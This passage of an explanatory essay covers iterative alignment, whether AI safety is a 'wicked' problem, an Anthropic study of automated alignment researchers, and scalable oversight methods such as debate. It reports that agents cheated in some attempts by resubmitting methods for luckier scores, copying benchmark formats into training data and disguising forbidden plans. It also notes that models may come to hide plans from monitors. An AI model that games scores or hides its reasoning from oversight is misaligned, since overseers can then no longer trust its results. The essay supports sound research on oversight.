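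Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because people will probably survive the others anyway. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects that this treats the kind of case people will face as fixed, when their actions now can affect it. A company that increases its systems' abilities in small steps, and studies each one before continuing, has more chances to learn than one that makes a single large jump. This gives developers a reason to keep their options open, but it doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden at every step.

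A more recent essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), considers a hopeful case in which an AI system already accepts correction in situations like those in its training. It explores whether people could carefully improve that system until it accepted correction everywhere. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

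The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about using the time before the critical try. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he proposes using AI agents for experimental work, especially for testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate other alignment research. He treats possible scheming by the agents as a separate problem. Starting with experiments makes sense because people can grade many of them before they have to rely on an agent's judgement. But an agent that tests a new method of oversight still has to choose which errors the method should catch, and a bad choice could make a poor method look reliable.

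### Are these problems wicked?

Writers who apply Rittel and Webber's framework to AI also disagree about how much people can test. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) denies that realistic and precise versions of its ten problems are wicked. It argues that technical problems, such as overcoming the limits of current AI, have accepted criteria for success and testable solutions. But it considers problems that directly involve human values, including aligning AI with human goals, "better candidates" for wickedness.

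*Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) is about using AI on planetary problems such as climate change and the loss of species. Developers usually test a model on examples held out from its training. Following Rittel and Webber, Pérez-Ortiz argues that neither a held-out set nor any other evaluation can fully assess a solution to a wicked problem, and that there is no sandbox for trying one safely.

Her example of self-driving cars shows what a narrow test can miss. She cites estimates that automation reduces a car's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average, but easier travel could make households drive 2 to 47 per cent more. Over their whole life, including manufacture, automated electric cars may cause about 8 per cent more emissions than ordinary ones. A test of fuel economy would miss these effects, which the later studies found by measuring more of the consequences.

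The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pérez-Ortiz accepts that some environmental problems are tame, such as orienting a wind farm's turbines to produce the most electricity. She also says that AI safety is about whether systems behave as intended, while her subject is what happens when people use well-behaved systems on a large scale.

The safety assessment doesn't fit neatly into either class. Whether a system is scheming has a true answer, as a chess problem does, and the developers agree on the answer they want, but they can't safely run the test that would settle it. More debate about values won't make that test safe, but it is needed to decide whether a 0.6 per cent chance that the system is bad, as in the example of the ten tests, is low enough to release it.

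### Anthropic's automated researchers

Some alignment failures are much easier to test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten that already have public benchmarks. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests). The study comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. An earlier Anthropic project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), found that AI agents could outperform human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

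For each failure, Chen and colleagues set five agents to work in parallel for up to 48 hours, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score before trying again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

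If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 70 after, the method closed half the gap to 100. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53 per cent. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

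Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations, the methods usually did better than no training. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

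Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good a method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. We can't tell from it how much of the agents' lead came from skill and how much from repeated attempts, which developers won't have when they release a dangerous system.

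### From ten known failures to an unknown one

The hidden benchmark is the most useful part of the study for judging what the agents might do about problems nobody can measure. It shows that a method can also improve scores on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop it. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to matter. But the hidden benchmark still tested the failure the agents were trying to fix. For agents working on deception, for example, it tested deception in a different way. The study doesn't show that reducing ten known failures would also reduce an eleventh that nobody had thought of.

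A further experiment comes closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the released version closed 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on Petri, and the reported result is also a Petri score, so it is weaker evidence of generalisation than the results on the hidden benchmarks. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems outside the ten, and Chen and colleagues warn against applying the result to alignment as a whole.

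A monitor confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues did not report any method that came from a cheating attempt. The monitor may have missed some cheating, partly because it ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

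Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain their own choice of failures with benchmarks, where a score can expose a bad method even if the method sounds convincing. They don't claim to have answered Bowkis and colleagues. They expect trouble with failures that are new, are very rare, or appear only after days of work. One of their suggestions is to train a model to forecast a new system's failures from those of earlier systems. It would have few generations of AI to learn from and would be least reliable when the new system was least like the old ones.

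### Training on tasks people can grade

Developers could train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. Suppose they want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can check those predictions. An agent that predicts well may have learned what makes a model honest, or it may only have learned the peculiarities of the tests. If every existing test misses a certain kind of lie, an agent can predict all the results without learning anything about that kind of lie.

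Some people in the field expect that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will improve judgement in general. Language models write well even though writing has no exact standard, which might seem to support this. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models on ratings of it directly. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a model that had never been trained on such ratings.

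Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems that only look hard to supervise, such as questions that only a specialist can grade, or research projects that were finished after the model's training text ended. Finished projects have the advantage that they can be graded by their results, since the ideation-execution study found that experts' early opinions of research ideas predicted little about how they turned out. Developers could train several copies of a model on different gradable tasks, then see which copy draws the best conclusions from these projects' early notes and data. If the same kind of training worked best in biology, economics and computer science, developers would have some reason to expect it to work in alignment too.

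They would still be extrapolating, because somebody would already know the answer to every test question. Sorting the questions by difficulty would make the extrapolation less uncertain. If the trained agents did as well on questions that took specialists a month to settle as on those that took a day, it would be more reasonable to trust them on a slightly harder one. If their scores fell steadily as the questions got harder, that would be a warning, even if their average was high.

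### Helping people judge the rest

The alternative is to improve the judgements themselves, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. In one version, an overseer divides a difficult question into easier ones and combines the answers. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a person only has to judge the point that decides the dispute.

Wentworth doubts that debate works when the judge knows too little. He imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right, and the obvious experiment is dangerous. Debate could still help a judge who knows somewhat more than the lord, so researchers need to measure how much a judge needs to know.

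Dividing the question also leaves some hard judgements. A person can check whether an experiment's code ran correctly, but she still has to decide whether the model it tested is enough like the one awaiting release. Rittel's planner faced the same difficulty when she split one judgement into nine and then had to combine them. In a safety assessment, combining the answers also requires estimating how likely they are to be wrong at the same time, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of oversight don't handle this well.

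One way to test an oversight method is to plant errors in research papers and see how many of them reviewers find. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 by themselves and a similar group catches 80 with the help of a debate, the improvement is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who calls every paper flawed would catch all 100. The planted errors would also need to include more than the mistakes people make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent hide the errors, which should produce some that human reviewers don't expect.

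Another proposal is to ask an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people can check thoroughly. The agent would score well if another agent, after reading only the new studies, could predict the conclusions of the original research. Reviewers would have much less to read. But if all the original papers rest on the same false theory, the highest-scoring studies will reproduce their false conclusions, so reviewers would still have to look for the false theory themselves.

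Forecasting events that tend to happen together would test more directly whether agents can combine related evidence. Suppose two neighbouring rivers each have a 10 per cent chance of flooding next year. An agent that treats the floods as independent will put the chance of both at 1 per cent. If the same storms feed both rivers, the true chance could be close to 10 per cent. Scoring many such forecasts would show whether the agent allows for shared causes. Success would be encouraging, but the agent could have learned how often the rivers flood together from decades of records, and no such record exists of safety tests that all missed the same dangerous system.
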